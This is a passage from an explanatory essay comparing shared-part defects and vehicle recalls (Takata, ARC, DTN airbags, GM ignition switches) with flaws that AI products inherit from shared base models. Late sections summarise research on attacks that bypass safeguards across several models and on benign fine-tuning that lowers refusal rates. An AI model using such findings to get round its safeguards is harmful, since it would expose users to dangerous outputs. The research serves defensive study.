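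The two findings are consistent because voting removed nearly all the failures from unique faults but left those from a shared fault in groups where at least two of the three programs had it. The worst program failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Voting removed its errors because the other two programs in a group could outvote it. But the worst group still failed 419 times. The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs shared a fault that appeared in the same 419 cases. About 31% of all possible groups contain at least two of those 18, and 31% of 419 is about 131, almost exactly the average number of failures that remained after voting.

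The beta-factor model supports the same conclusion. If three versions each fail 1% of the time and a tenth of those failures have a common cause, the majority is wrong about 0.12% of the time. That is four times as often as independence would predict, but one-eighth as often as with a single version. Multiplying the probabilities would therefore be dangerously optimistic, but a safety engineer who rejected additional versions altogether would give up a large gain. Knight and Leveson themselves warned against concluding that the method does not work.

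The new experiment is limited because it used one small, precisely specified task and one attempt per combination of agent, model and language. Voting is also most valuable when nobody knows which version is best. In this experiment, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, so anyone who could identify one of them in advance would not need a vote.

Cost used to be the main objection to writing several independent versions of a program. According to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code, N versions cost around N times as much as one, but AI has greatly reduced the cost of writing programs. Even two versions can be useful, though there is no majority to settle a disagreement. The Airbus A310, for example, ran two programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings, and the system disconnected if their results differed too much. This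 works only if a disagreement is easy to recognise and stopping is safe. Disagreement between two chatbots can be hard to recognise because they may word the same correct advice quite differently.

### How often models from different companies make the same mistakes

A product maker that adds a second provider's model may gain less independence than it expects. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%. In another set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

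Two models' errors matched more often when the models came from the same company or had the same basic design. Errors also matched more often between more accurate models, even across companies. One reason may be that accurate models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors are on questions with an especially tempting wrong answer. If so, the overlap would resemble the students' shared difficulty with geometry and would not require a shared component.

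More recent models show a similar pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of which of two answers was better and measured the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. On one set of questions, the average correlation was about as high for leading models from different providers (0.42) as for different versions of Google's Gemini (0.40).

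By a standard formula for such correlations, the average of N estimates whose errors have an average correlation of r is as informative as the average of N / (1 + (N − 1)r) independent estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different small models estimating unfamiliar quantities. At that correlation, 30 estimates are as informative as about 1.65 independent ones.

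Correlations between pairs of models, however, do not determine how often all of them fail together. For example, three models could each get two of four questions wrong, with every pair sharing exactly one error. The shared errors could fall on three different questions, so that at least one model is right on every question, or on the same question, so that all three models get it wrong. The pairwise correlations are the same in both cases.

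Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured joint failure directly for 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, while a calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The count is small, and some of the 17 may reflect mistakes in the answer key or the automatic grading, which would count against every model. Chen had already found and corrected one grading program that misread long answers. The best models of 2026 also solve far harder problems than these, so the 5.2% may well overstate how often all the models truly fail.

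Shared errors also explain why voting can do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested a group of 17 models that answer questions about images. Five belonged to one family, and their shared errors helped outvote the best model when it was right. The coding experiment compared voting with the average program, not the best one, so these results do not contradict it.

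An attacker may also be able to exploit the same weakness in several models. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many different attacks it takes to get past the safeguards of every model in a group. The result can range from one, if the same attack works on all of them, to the number of models in the group, if each needs its own. For eight models from five providers, the average was about 5.4, so the weaknesses overlapped but were far from identical.

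The researchers then trained all eight models on the outputs of one other model, DeepSeek-R1, and the average number of attacks needed fell to 4.1. This suggests that a common teacher can reduce the protection that comes from using different models. Part of the fall may have come from the training making individual models easier to attack, as it did in a similar test on smaller models. But in that test, the models' individual resistance fell by only about 5%, while the number of attacks needed fell by 15%. The method can also miss attacks that work on more models at once, so the true number needed may be lower.

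### Whether shared errors reach the people who use AI

Errors that several models share do the most damage if people adopt them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for signs of this on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Spiro first asked three older models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, three such forecasts are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

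That figure probably overstates how far the models share a flaw. Each model's error is the difference between its forecast and the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If three models all give an unlikely event a 20% chance and it happens, all three are wrong by 80 percentage points, even if 20% was a reasonable forecast.

Spiro tested whether human forecasters had picked up the models' errors by examining 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but they also moved towards the truth, as expected when news arrives. After allowing for this, Spiro found no clear influence of the models.

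This result is weak evidence that people resist shared errors. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were much more accurate than those of any of the three models. People who consult a chatbot because they know little about a subject may rely on it more.

Spiro also compared the topics on which people and models were too confident that something would happen. The two patterns were already similar before ChatGPT existed, which suggests that the models learned these errors from human writing. This finding is tentative because the comparison covered only five topics. If it is right, a human reviewer may be a less independent check on a model than a second supplier is on the first.

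### When a better shared algorithm leads to worse decisions

Sharing a component can do harm even if the component isn't defective. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove this for a simple model of hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). Two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a somewhat more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked remaining candidate.

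If both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking, and the firm that chooses second has to take a lower-ranked candidate. If they use separate evaluators, the second firm may spot an excellent candidate whom the first underrated. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, under two fairly mild conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better by adopting the algorithm, whatever its rival does, but both end up worse off than if neither had adopted it.

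An invented example shows how this happens. Three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 points to a firm. A human evaluator puts the best one first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. For both, the more pairs of candidates a ranking puts in the wrong order, the less likely that ranking is. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
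|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm gains by switching to the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both switch, each gets 1.236 points instead of 1.241. The loss is tiny here, and it would disappear if the algorithm were much better than the evaluators. A perfect algorithm would always find the two best candidates, so sharing it would not harm the firms. The argument also depends on the firms competing for the same people, so it does not apply to two hospitals that use one model to summarise their own patients' records.

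The main danger for job applicants is that every firm rejects the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% would get no interview from any firm. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model for the same job, the figure would be 75%, because they would all interview the same quarter.

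Some applicants may be rejected everywhere because they suit none of the jobs. Kim and colleagues also cite theoretical work in which a shared algorithm benefits applicants on average, because those who get several offers can choose the job they like best. No recall could deal with the harm of being rejected everywhere, since the algorithm works as intended and the harm comes only from its widespread use.

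### The case for sharing

The ten-product example assumed that a shared part is as likely to be defective as a separate one. It may be less likely, since the company can test it more heavily. If the extra testing reduced the chance of a defect from 1% to 0.1%, the expected number of defective products would fall from 0.1 to 0.01. All ten would still fail together if the part was defective.

How much more reliable the shared part must be than separate parts depends on how quickly harm grows with the number of defects. If ten defects are ten times as bad as one, sharing reduces the expected harm as long as the shared part is less likely to be defective than a separate one. If harm grows with the square of the number, so that ten defects at once are 100 times as bad as one, the shared part's chance of a defect has to be below about 0.11%, which is about a ninth of the chance for a separate part.

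Testing alone may not make a shared part reliable enough. Ford's shared brake rotors became more reliable with experience, but rotors designed for one model were still more reliable. Knight and Leveson suggested that testing may tend to catch unusual mistakes and miss the subtle ones that many people make. If so, more tests of the same kind would help less and less.

A shared part makes faults easier to notice, provided that someone adds up the complaints across models. If a fault leads to one complaint a year for every 10,000 cars, there will be five complaints a year about a model with 50,000 cars sold, which could easily look like chance. For five such models with the same part, there will be 25.

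When products share a part, one correction can also work for all of them. Hyundai and Kia used the same kind of software remedy for all six models with the faulty charging unit, whereas six unrelated designs might have needed six investigations. The 18 programs with the same geometrical fault failed together, but each had its own code and would need its own correction. Similarly, when base models from different providers make the same mistake, their users face the risk of a shared flaw, but no single provider can correct it for all of them.

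## Tracing a defect and deciding which cars to recall

Complaints about one car model can be evidence of a defect in another that shares the part, but only if someone makes the connection. In the United States, carmakers, suppliers and NHTSA share the work of establishing that a defect exists, finding the vehicles that contain the part and deciding how many of them to recall. The last decision causes the most dispute, because a part may have failed in only a few of the models that use it.

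### From complaints to a finding of a defect

Drivers can report problems directly to NHTSA. By October 2025 its database held about 2.05 million complaint records, according to Jones, Kempegowda and colleagues in *A Check Engine Light for the Automotive Industry*. Each record gives the make, model, model year and component type, along with the driver's account.

Carmakers also learn of faults from warranty claims, because dealers bill them for the repair and can send back the broken part. Hyundai's engineers first noticed heat damage in the charging units that way. But claims decline as warranties expire, and many defects appear late. Jones and colleagues note that 30.6% of the vehicles recalled since 1996 were at least four years old when they were recalled, and 18.8% were at least six.

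Federal law also requires manufacturers to send NHTSA early-warning reports, and about 337 companies do. If the agency discovers a trend, it uses these reports with its other data to decide whether to open an investigation. The reports can include claims about deaths abroad, so a crash in another country can be evidence about a part in American cars. Under NHTSA's instructions, a manufacturer may leave out such a claim if no substantially similar vehicle is on sale in the United States, or if the claim specifically blames a component that the US vehicle does not share.

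*NHTSA Issues the First Defect Recall Order in Decades*, an analysis by the US law firm Sidley, counts 997 recalls of vehicles and equipment in 2025. Manufacturers began 88% of them without NHTSA's involvement, and the other 12% followed an NHTSA investigation. If a company refuses to recall a product that NHTSA considers defective, the agency can publish an initial decision, take public comments, issue a final decision and order a recall. It almost never issues such an order, because companies usually agree to a recall or settle first.

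The law sets no minimum number of failures. In a 1975 case about General Motors truck wheels, a federal appeals court required a "significant number of failures", meaning only more than a trivial number. Two years later, the same court found that a defect presents an unreasonable risk if it makes a vital component fail. A few failures may therefore be enough for an airbag but not for door trim.

### What a recall report must contain

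Once a company or NHTSA determines that a defect affects safety, the company has five working days to report it. This requirement is in NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), usually called Part 573 after its place in the federal regulations. The details here follow the 2020 edition. CustomsMobile's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* shows the same section headings as of June 2026, and FindLaw's *Defect and noncompliance responsibility* (2025) has the same wording in the section on who is responsible.

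The five-day deadline starts when the company decides that a defect exists, not at the first sign of trouble. About 17 months passed between the first signs of heat damage in Hyundai's charging units and the first recall. A company can put off the deadline by putting off the decision, but it takes a legal risk by doing so. Its report must include a chronology of the main events, with the dates it received warranty claims and field reports, so NHTSA can see how long the company waited.

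The first version of the report must at least name the company, identify the vehicles or parts, and describe the defect and its danger. The company may add other details once it has confirmed them. If it later learns that the recall population is wrong, it has another five working days to correct the report.

The company must also explain how it chose which vehicles to recall and how they differ from similar ones it left out. For a shared part, it can't explain this well unless it understands the cause. BMW could limit one recall to 309 cars because it had traced a bad weld through production records. Honda left out vehicles sold in states with little road salt because salt corroded the subframes. If the fault is in the design, a car's production date is a poor reason to leave it out unless the design changed on that date.

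Finally, the company must estimate the percentage of the recall population that will "actually contain" the defect. Part 573 gives no method. It also does not specify whether a car with a faulty design contains the defect before anything has broken, which may be why carmakers' estimates are so often 1% or 100%. A company that considers the defect too minor to matter can petition NHTSA for an exemption, but it still has to file the report.

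### When a supplier sells to several carmakers

A carmaker is legally responsible for every safety defect in its new vehicles, including defects in parts it bought. If only one carmaker uses a part, either the carmaker or the supplier can file the defect report for both. If several carmakers use it, the supplier must report on the part and each carmaker must report on its own vehicles.

The work is divided this way because a supplier knows who bought the part but often not which cars it went into. The supplier must therefore report the name, address and telephone number of every manufacturer that bought the part for new vehicles or equipment. Each carmaker can then search its production records for the affected cars. The carmaker must also report who made the part or, if it doesn't know, who sold it the part. With both reports, investigators can trace a defect from the supplier to the cars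 or from the cars back to the supplier.

In January 2020, Takata began its last major recall of airbag inflators, the metal canisters that fill airbags with gas. It recalled 10 million inflators that it had sold to 14 carmakers, and the carmakers then worked out which models were affected and began their own recalls, according to WHDH's *Takata recall of 10M inflators could be last of air bag saga*.

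The list of buyers has gaps. It names companies rather than vehicles. If a supplier sells inflators to a company that assembles complete airbag units, the list may name that company but not the carmakers it supplies. The list also does not have to include repair shops, because they are not manufacturers. Above all, the search depends on records that correctly distinguish one version of a part from another.

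### The ignition switch that kept its part number

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small General Motors (GM) cars turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move it out of the "run" position, which shut off the engine and disabled the airbags. In April 2006 a GM engineer approved a stronger version from the supplier, Delphi, but the part number stayed the same, so GM could not use it to tell the old switches from the new ones.

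The lawyer Anton Valukas described the consequences in a 2014 report that GM commissioned. GM's investigators noticed that airbags failed to deploy in crashes much less often in models from 2008 onwards than in earlier cars. Because the part number had not changed, they had no reason to think the switch had and looked elsewhere for the cause. In 2013 an engineer working for the family of a woman killed in a Cobalt compared an old switch with a new one and found the difference. GM began the recall in February 2014 and later paid a $35 million penalty for reporting the defect too late.

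The unchanged part number also made the recall larger. Most cars from 2008 onwards were built with the better switch, but mechanics might later have fitted an old one as a replacement, and GM could not tell from its records which cars had received one. In March 2014 GM therefore added about 824,000 later cars in the United States to the recall. Press reports at the time estimated that about 5,000 of these might contain an old switch, or roughly one in 165.

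Hyundai had the opposite problem with its charging units, because units with six different part numbers could all fail in the same way. A search by part number can therefore miss cars that have the defect or include cars that don't. Engineers also need a record of what changed in the part and when.

### Early signals in drivers' complaints

Complaints to NHTSA might have revealed GM's ignition switch defect much sooner. Jones and colleagues, from the company DrivePulse and Georgetown University, developed a statistical method that searches these complaints for unusual increases, and tested it on the GM recalls.

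The method compares shares of complaints rather than raw counts, which would make a popular car such as the Honda Accord look more troublesome than a Land Rover Discovery just because more people drive Accords. For each combination of vehicle and component, the program calculates how far the share of complaints departs from its usual level. It then tests, over successive 180-day windows, whether the departure is too large to be due to chance, and counts a sustained increase as an "event".

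For 19 of the 24 recalled GM vehicles, the method found an event before the recall, on average 7.43 years earlier. About 62% of these events fell between 2001 and 2007, when people inside GM already knew of the problem but the company had not acted. This timing makes it more likely that the signals were real, because chance events would be unlikely to cluster in those years.

The result is far from showing that NHTSA could have caught the defect with this method. The researchers chose a case in which they already knew the answer. Across all vehicles, the method found 15,490 events in NHTSA's complaints between 1996 and 2025, or about 530 a year, and half of them involved eight complaints or fewer. With so many alarms, some will precede a recall by coincidence, especially if an alarm can come seven years before the recall and still count. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that many events never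 led to a recall and that many recalls came without a rise in complaints. Nobody has determined which of the other events reflected real defects, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

The method also examines each model separately. Pooling complaints about models that share a part would give a stronger signal, but a complaint record does not identify the part's supplier or design, so someone would first have to link the complaints to carmakers' parts records.

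Carmakers may be slow to recall cars even when the signal of a defect is clear. Jones and colleagues cite research in which carmakers took longer to issue a recall after discovering a defect if they blamed a supplier, the fault lay in the design, or many models were affected. A design fault in a supplier's part that many models share meets all three conditions. GM's delay was also mainly a failure to act on what its staff knew.

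### How the Takata recalls grew

Takata's recalls began with a few thousand cars and grew to cover nearly every airbag inflator of one basic design. The propellant, which burns to produce the gas, was ammonium nitrate. Moisture and repeated temperature changes slowly damage ammonium nitrate, so it burns too fast and can burst the canister. By November 2026, defective Takata inflators had caused at least 28 deaths and more than 400 injuries in the United States, according to Claims Journal's *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk* (2026).

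In November 2008 Honda recalled about 4,000 cars, believing that production errors had caused the fault. Recalls of more batches followed. In 2014, when inflator ruptures seemed to be concentrated in humid places, carmakers began regional recalls in areas including Florida, Hawaii and Puerto Rico. Each recall was based on the failures known at the time, but inflators later ruptured in cars it had not covered.

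In May 2016 NHTSA and Takata agreed to extend the recalls to all frontal inflators that used ammonium nitrate without a drying agent. This added 35 to 40 million inflators to the roughly 29 million already under recall, including types with no known ruptures. Researchers had by then concluded that long exposure to heat and humidity made the propellant dangerous, so a type with no ruptures might simply be newer or more common in drier places. The agreement therefore scheduled the oldest inflators and the most humid regions first.

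Recalls were then limited to inflators without a drying agent, but some inflators with one have since been recalled too. In 2017 Takata recalled 2.7 million driver-side inflators that used calcium sulfate as the drying agent, in vehicles made by Ford, Mazda and Nissan. The recall did not cover every inflator with a drying agent, according to NHTSA's summary. Two years later Honda recalled about 1.2 million vehicles after an explosion injured a driver's arm. WSVN's *Honda recalls 1.2M more vehicles with dangerous air bags* reports that the inflators were replacements from earlier recalls, and that the companies had thought they were safe because they contained a drying agent.

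In November 2026 Honda and Toyota recalled another 1.6 million vehicles whose airbag inflators had a drying agent, before any of these inflators had ruptured. Independent groups had analysed inflators and simulated how they would deteriorate. According to NHTSA, quoted in Claims Journal, the two companies saw "early evidence of degradation risk". Honda limited its recall of 810,592 vehicles to 14 hot and humid states and territories. ABC News' *Honda recalling more than 810,000 vehicles due to airbag inflator issue* (2026) attributes the problem to long exposure to high humidity and large changes in temperature.

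Honda's new recall is regional, like those of 2014. Carmakers then drew the boundary around places where inflators had already exploded, but Honda based its new one on measurements and simulations of how the propellant ages. The new boundary may still be too narrow, since cars move between states, and other carmakers are still testing their inflators.

### The dispute over ARC's inflators

NHTSA tried a similarly broad approach with inflators from ARC Automotive and met much stronger resistance. The inflators were in about 49 million US vehicles. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that 13 carmakers had used them between 2000 and early 2018. GM estimated that a recall could affect up to 15% of registered US motor vehicles. Delphi, which supplied GM's ignition switch, had also made some of the inflators.

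NHTSA knew of seven ARC air bag inflators that had ruptured on US roads, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Retreats From Massive ARC Air Bag Recall*. It suspected that welding debris could block an inflator's gas outlet, causing pressure to build until the canister burst. According to CBT News' *NHTSA investigates defective airbag inflators in 49 million vehicles as potential recall*, the agency argued that only a crash could reveal which inflators would fail. If so, a carmaker cannot inspect its cars and replace only the dangerous inflators.

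On 27 April 2023 NHTSA asked ARC to recall the inflators. The company refused, noting in its reply that the agency had only "tentatively concluded" that they were defective (ARC Automotive, 2023). NHTSA issued an initial decision that September. In the summer of 2024 it published a longer one, partly to make sure that the decision covered every vehicle and manufacturer that a recall order would affect, according to its notice.

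On 18 December 2024, the agency put off the recall. Claims Journal's *US Backs Off Effort to Recall About 50 Million Air Bag Parts* (2024) reported that it had received comments about manufacturing differences between plants and announced that "further investigation is warranted". Ratchet+Wrench's *NHTSA puts off recall of Delphi ARC Automotive airbags* quotes a statement in which NHTSA asked for more information on how the inflators differed between carmakers' vehicles, factories and production lines. The matter was still pending when Sidley wrote about NHTSA's recall powers after the end of April 2026. GM had already recalled 1 million vehicles with ARC inflators in May 2023, after a rupture injured a driver's face.

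Several carmakers objected that none of the millions of inflators in their vehicles had ruptured. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because seven ruptures spread over 13 carmakers must leave at least six with none, even if all the inflators are equally dangerous. If each rupture was equally likely to occur in any of the 49 million vehicles, a carmaker with 5 million of them would have had a (1 − 5/49)⁷ chance, or 47%, of seeing no ruptures. For a carmaker with 1 million, the chance would have been 87%.

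But seven ruptures are also too few to show that the inflators are equally dangerous, and the suspected cause supports the carmakers' argument. Takata's propellant was part of the design, so every inflator without a drying agent contained a material that would deteriorate. Weld debris, however, arises during production. If one factory welded differently or removed the debris more carefully, its inflators might be much safer despite following the same design. The differences between plants therefore matter in deciding whether all 49 million vehicles have the defect.

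### The order on DTN inflators

On 29 April 2026 NHTSA issued its first recall order in decades, for airbag inflators that no carmaker had chosen. NHTSA's *Final Decision That Certain Frontal Driver Air Bag Inflators Contain a Safety Defect* covers inflators marked "DTN60DB", which appears to refer to the Chinese company Jilin Province Detiannuo Safety Technology, or DTN. Unknown importers had brought the inflators into the United States, probably illegally. In at least ten of the twelve known ruptures, someone had installed the inflator after an earlier crash set off the original airbag.

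The twelve ruptures killed ten people and severely injured two. All were in Chevrolet Malibus and Hyundai Sonatas, but NHTSA found nothing to suggest that the danger was limited to those models. It therefore defined the scope by the marking on the part and two barcode numbers rather than by car model. Daily Voice's *11 Killed By Banned Air Bag Inflators, Feds Say* (2026) reports that four months later an inflator with this marking killed the driver of a Chevrolet Equinox in Dallas, the first known death in that model. An order limited to Malibus and Sonatas would not have covered that car.

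DTN replied that the inflators might be counterfeits and that faulty installation might have caused the deaths. NHTSA answered that autopsy and police reports linked the injuries directly to the ruptured inflators, and that the parts were dangerous whoever had made them. It also argued that every one of these inflators known to have been in a crash had ruptured. But investigators would have had little reason to check the marking on an inflator that worked, so the true failure rate may be below 100%. Ten deaths are still ample evidence of an unreasonable risk.

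The order requires every manufacturer and importer of the inflators to notify owners and provide a remedy, and it bans anyone from selling the inflators. The ban is the more practical measure because NHTSA could not estimate how many were in use and, as Sidley reports, acknowledged that "a traditional recall is unlikely". There is no supplier's list of buyers, and carmakers have records only of the airbags their factories installed. Owners who look up their car by its vehicle identification number may therefore find no warning, according to News 12's *Deadly replacement air bags may not show up in VIN recall searches* (2026). AI models with open weights can create a similar gap, since people may pass on copies without the provider's knowledge.

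NHTSA moved much faster than it had with ARC. It issued the order just over six months after opening its formal investigation, although the first complaint had arrived in June 2023. The evidence was stronger, and a broad order also cost law-abiding companies very little because no carmaker had to replace millions of parts. The agency could also expect little legal resistance in the United States.

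### Recalling by shared design or by observed failure

As these cases show, a carmaker can recall every vehicle with the same design or only those in groups where the part has already failed. Honda and Toyota's latest recall falls between these approaches because it relied on evidence that the inflators were deteriorating.

| Inflators | Evidence of danger | Extent in the United States | Basis for the scope |
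|---|---|---|---|
| Takata, frontal, without a drying agent | At least 28 deaths | About 70 million inflators | Shared design |
| Takata, with a drying agent (Honda and Toyota, November 2026) | Signs of deterioration, no ruptures | About 1.1 million vehicles | Analysis and simulation |
| ARC | Seven ruptures | About 49 million vehicles | Not yet decided |
| DTN | Twelve ruptures, ten deaths by April 2026 | Unknown | Marking on the part |

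The best argument for recalling cars based on a shared design is that failures appear late and unevenly. An airbag may sit unused for 15 years, so a dangerous inflator can look like a safe one until a crash. If engineers understand the cause and know that other models share it, waiting for each model to fail means letting someone get hurt before recalling it. Seven and a half years passed between Honda's first recall and the agreement to cover every frontal Takata inflator without a drying agent.

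A recall that is too narrow can also waste repairs. According to WHDH's *Honda to recall 1.6M vehicles, finish Takata recalls early*, Honda later recalled 1.6 million vehicles that had received new inflators early in the process, because Takata had made the replacements too. The owners had to bring their cars in again, and many had been driving with an inflator they reasonably thought was safe.

The best argument for choosing which cars to recall by observed failures is that parts with the same name may not share the same defect. If the fault comes from one production line, recalling every car with that part means spending most of the money on replacing sound parts. It can also delay urgent repairs, because suppliers can make only so many replacements at once. Each replacement carries some risk of a bad installation or a new defect. Owners who receive many notices about remote dangers may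 also take the next one less seriously.

A simple calculation compares the two errors. Let *d* be the chance that an airbag deploys during the rest of the car's life, *r* the chance that the inflator ruptures when it does, *H* the harm from a rupture in dollars, and *c* the cost of a replacement. Replacing the inflator prevents more harm than it costs if *d* × *r* × *H* is greater than *c*. With invented values of 5% for *d*, $10 million for *H* and $200 for *c*, replacement is worthwhile if more than one deployment in 2,500 would rupture the inflator.

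The worst Takata inflators were far above that threshold. In 2016 NHTSA warned that inflators in certain 2001 to 2003 Hondas and Acuras had ruptured in as many as half of laboratory tests. ARC's inflators seem to rupture much less often than the threshold on average. If one in 20 of the 49 million has deployed, seven ruptures amount to one in 350,000 deployments, or about 1/140 of the threshold.

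But the average rupture rate can be low even when one group of inflators is dangerous. If all seven ruptures came from a production line that had made only 300,000 inflators, the rate for that line would be about one in 2,100 deployments, and replacing its inflators would be worthwhile. The answer to NHTSA's question about differences between factories could therefore justify recalling a few hundred thousand vehicles, even though recalling all 49 million is not justified. Until someone identifies such a group, a carmaker that recalls nothing may be leaving dangerous inflators on the road.

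For a rare part, "no known rupture" is weak evidence of safety. By a standard statistical rule, if a part has worked *n* times without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 3/*n*. To show that a type of inflator is below the threshold of one in 2,500, a carmaker would need about 7,500 deployments without a rupture. At a 5% deployment rate, a type fitted to a million cars would have 50,000 deployments, which is more than enough. A type fitted to 20,000 cars would have only 1,000, too few to show that its rupture rate is below the threshold even if none ruptured.

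Even 7,500 safe deployments would be poor evidence if the part deteriorates with age, because most would have involved younger inflators. Laboratory tests on old parts from hot and humid places can provide the missing evidence if they can detect the fault. Such tests gave Honda and Toyota a reason to act before anyone was hurt. NHTSA argued that the fault in ARC's inflators can be detected only when they deploy. If so, laboratory tests would help less, because firing an inflator destroys it. Engineers could still test samples to compare factories, but if only one inflator in 350,000 ruptures, they would have to fire about a million from each factory to see three ruptures.

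## Finding which AI products have a base model's flaw

Anyone with access to an AI product can test it thousands of times, which is impossible with an airbag inflator. Checking one product for a known flaw is therefore fairly easy. Deciding which products to check is harder, because many product makers alter the base model before selling it. An inflator in a Honda is the same object that left the supplier's factory, whereas fine-tuning can change every parameter of a model. Whether a flaw survives depends on the kind of flaw and how the product maker used the base model.

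### Hosted models with added instructions

A product that calls a hosted model or runs an unmodified copy of open weights has all the base model's flaws, although users may not encounter them if the product has a filter or covers only a narrow subject. The product's maker can also try to suppress a flaw by giving the model an instruction.

In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested how well instructions work against social bias. They gave four models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun. In a sentence such as "The mechanic phoned the secretary because he was late", the model has to decide who was late. For each of 40 occupations, they calculated how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female. They first measured this gap from the model's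 raw word predictions, then measured it again with the task written out as an instruction, sometimes with a few worked examples.

In every model, the correlation between the two sets of gaps was at least 0.94, so each model kept linking the same occupations with men or women. The gaps did shrink with worked examples, from an average of 22% to 11% in the largest Llama model but only from 29% to 27% in Falcon. The correlation was weaker for religion (at least 0.69) and nationality (at least 0.42). None of several instructions designed to remove bias worked consistently across models and tasks.

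A product maker therefore can't assume that its instructions have removed a flaw. A narrow flaw may be easier to suppress than a bias that affects many answers, because a filter can look for one kind of request.

A product maker's additions can also cause problems that the base model alone would not. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) point out that the parts of an AI product may amplify, dampen or cancel one another's effects. In their hypothetical example, an employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another AI service classifies the case as a crisis, and the language model writes a crisis response. As a result, the company receives a formal report about a moment of stress. Replacing the language model might not change this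 outcome, because its response was reasonable given the input.

### Whether fine-tuned products fail the same people

If several products inherit one flaw, they should make mistakes about the same people. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues divided how often several models all failed the same person by how often that would happen by chance. For example, if two models each fail 10% of people, by chance they would both fail the same 1% or so. If they actually both fail the same 3%, the ratio is 3.

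Sharing training data usually raised this ratio. In one test, the researchers used US census records to train separate models to predict whether people had jobs, how their incomes compared with the poverty line and whether they had health insurance. They ran similar tests on other datasets. Models trained on the same people's records generally failed the same individuals more often than models trained on different people's records. The two groups of models had almost identical error rates, so a company that compared only accuracy would have noticed no difference.

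The researchers also tested the effect of sharing a base model. They built models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some started from CLIP, a base model for images, and others from random parameters. The models that started from random parameters failed the same people most often, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They suggested that these models had learned the same quirks because they had seen only the celebrity photographs, while CLIP had already learned from a much larger collection.

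Failures also coincided more when the researchers left CLIP unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top of it than when they fine-tuned the whole model. They found the same difference with RoBERTa, a language model that they adapted to four tasks, including sorting news articles and recognising hate speech. They could compare RoBERTa's failures only by gender, because the four tasks did not involve the same individuals.

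Another method changed less than 0.1% of RoBERTa's parameters, but failures coincided about as much as they did with full fine-tuning. So a regulator could not sensibly decide which products a recall covers by the share of the base model's parameters each product has kept. The models in these experiments were small and only classified images or text, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current chatbots.

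According to Sivakumar and colleagues, most other early studies found that a base model's bias was a poor guide to its bias after fine-tuning. But many of those studies measured bias one way before fine-tuning and another way afterwards, which could hide a real connection. When Sivakumar and colleagues used the same measure throughout, the correlation between a model's biases before and after it learned to follow instructions was above 0.98 for Mistral and Falcon. Those models had received only general training, so a product maker's more specialised fine-tuning might change the pattern of bias more.

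A property of the base model can also do lasting harm even if fine-tuning removes it. Hopkins and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models to tell land birds from water birds in photographs. Water birds usually appeared in front of water, so a model could learn to rely on the background instead of the bird. They trained base models with a penalty of varying strength for treating land and water backgrounds differently. They then fine-tuned each base model with a further penalty, which they also varied.

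Fine-tuning could remove the fairness rule a base model had learned. However, the stricter that rule had been, the more accuracy a fine-tuned model lost when it was made fair. The base model's rule affected this trade-off more than the rule the researchers applied during fine-tuning. If a provider corrects a flaw in its base model, a product maker may therefore lose the correction in fine-tuning and still end up with a less accurate product.

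### When fine-tuning weakens safeguards

Providers train most chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning can weaken these refusals even if the new training data are harmless. *SafeTune* (2026) measured this in 16 cases that combined four small models with up to five kinds of ordinary training data. The table shows the change in each model's refusal rate for harmful requests, in percentage points, averaged over seven tests. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

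| Training data | Llama 3.1 (8) | Llama 3.2 (3) | Gemma 3 (4) | Qwen 3 (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −2.8 | −5.6 | 0.0 | −4.6 |
| Programming | −29.2 | −64.5 | −22.9 | −0.3 |
| General instructions | −39.9 | −44.2 | −26.4 | −31.1 |
| Medicine | −23.8 | −15.7 | not tested | not tested |
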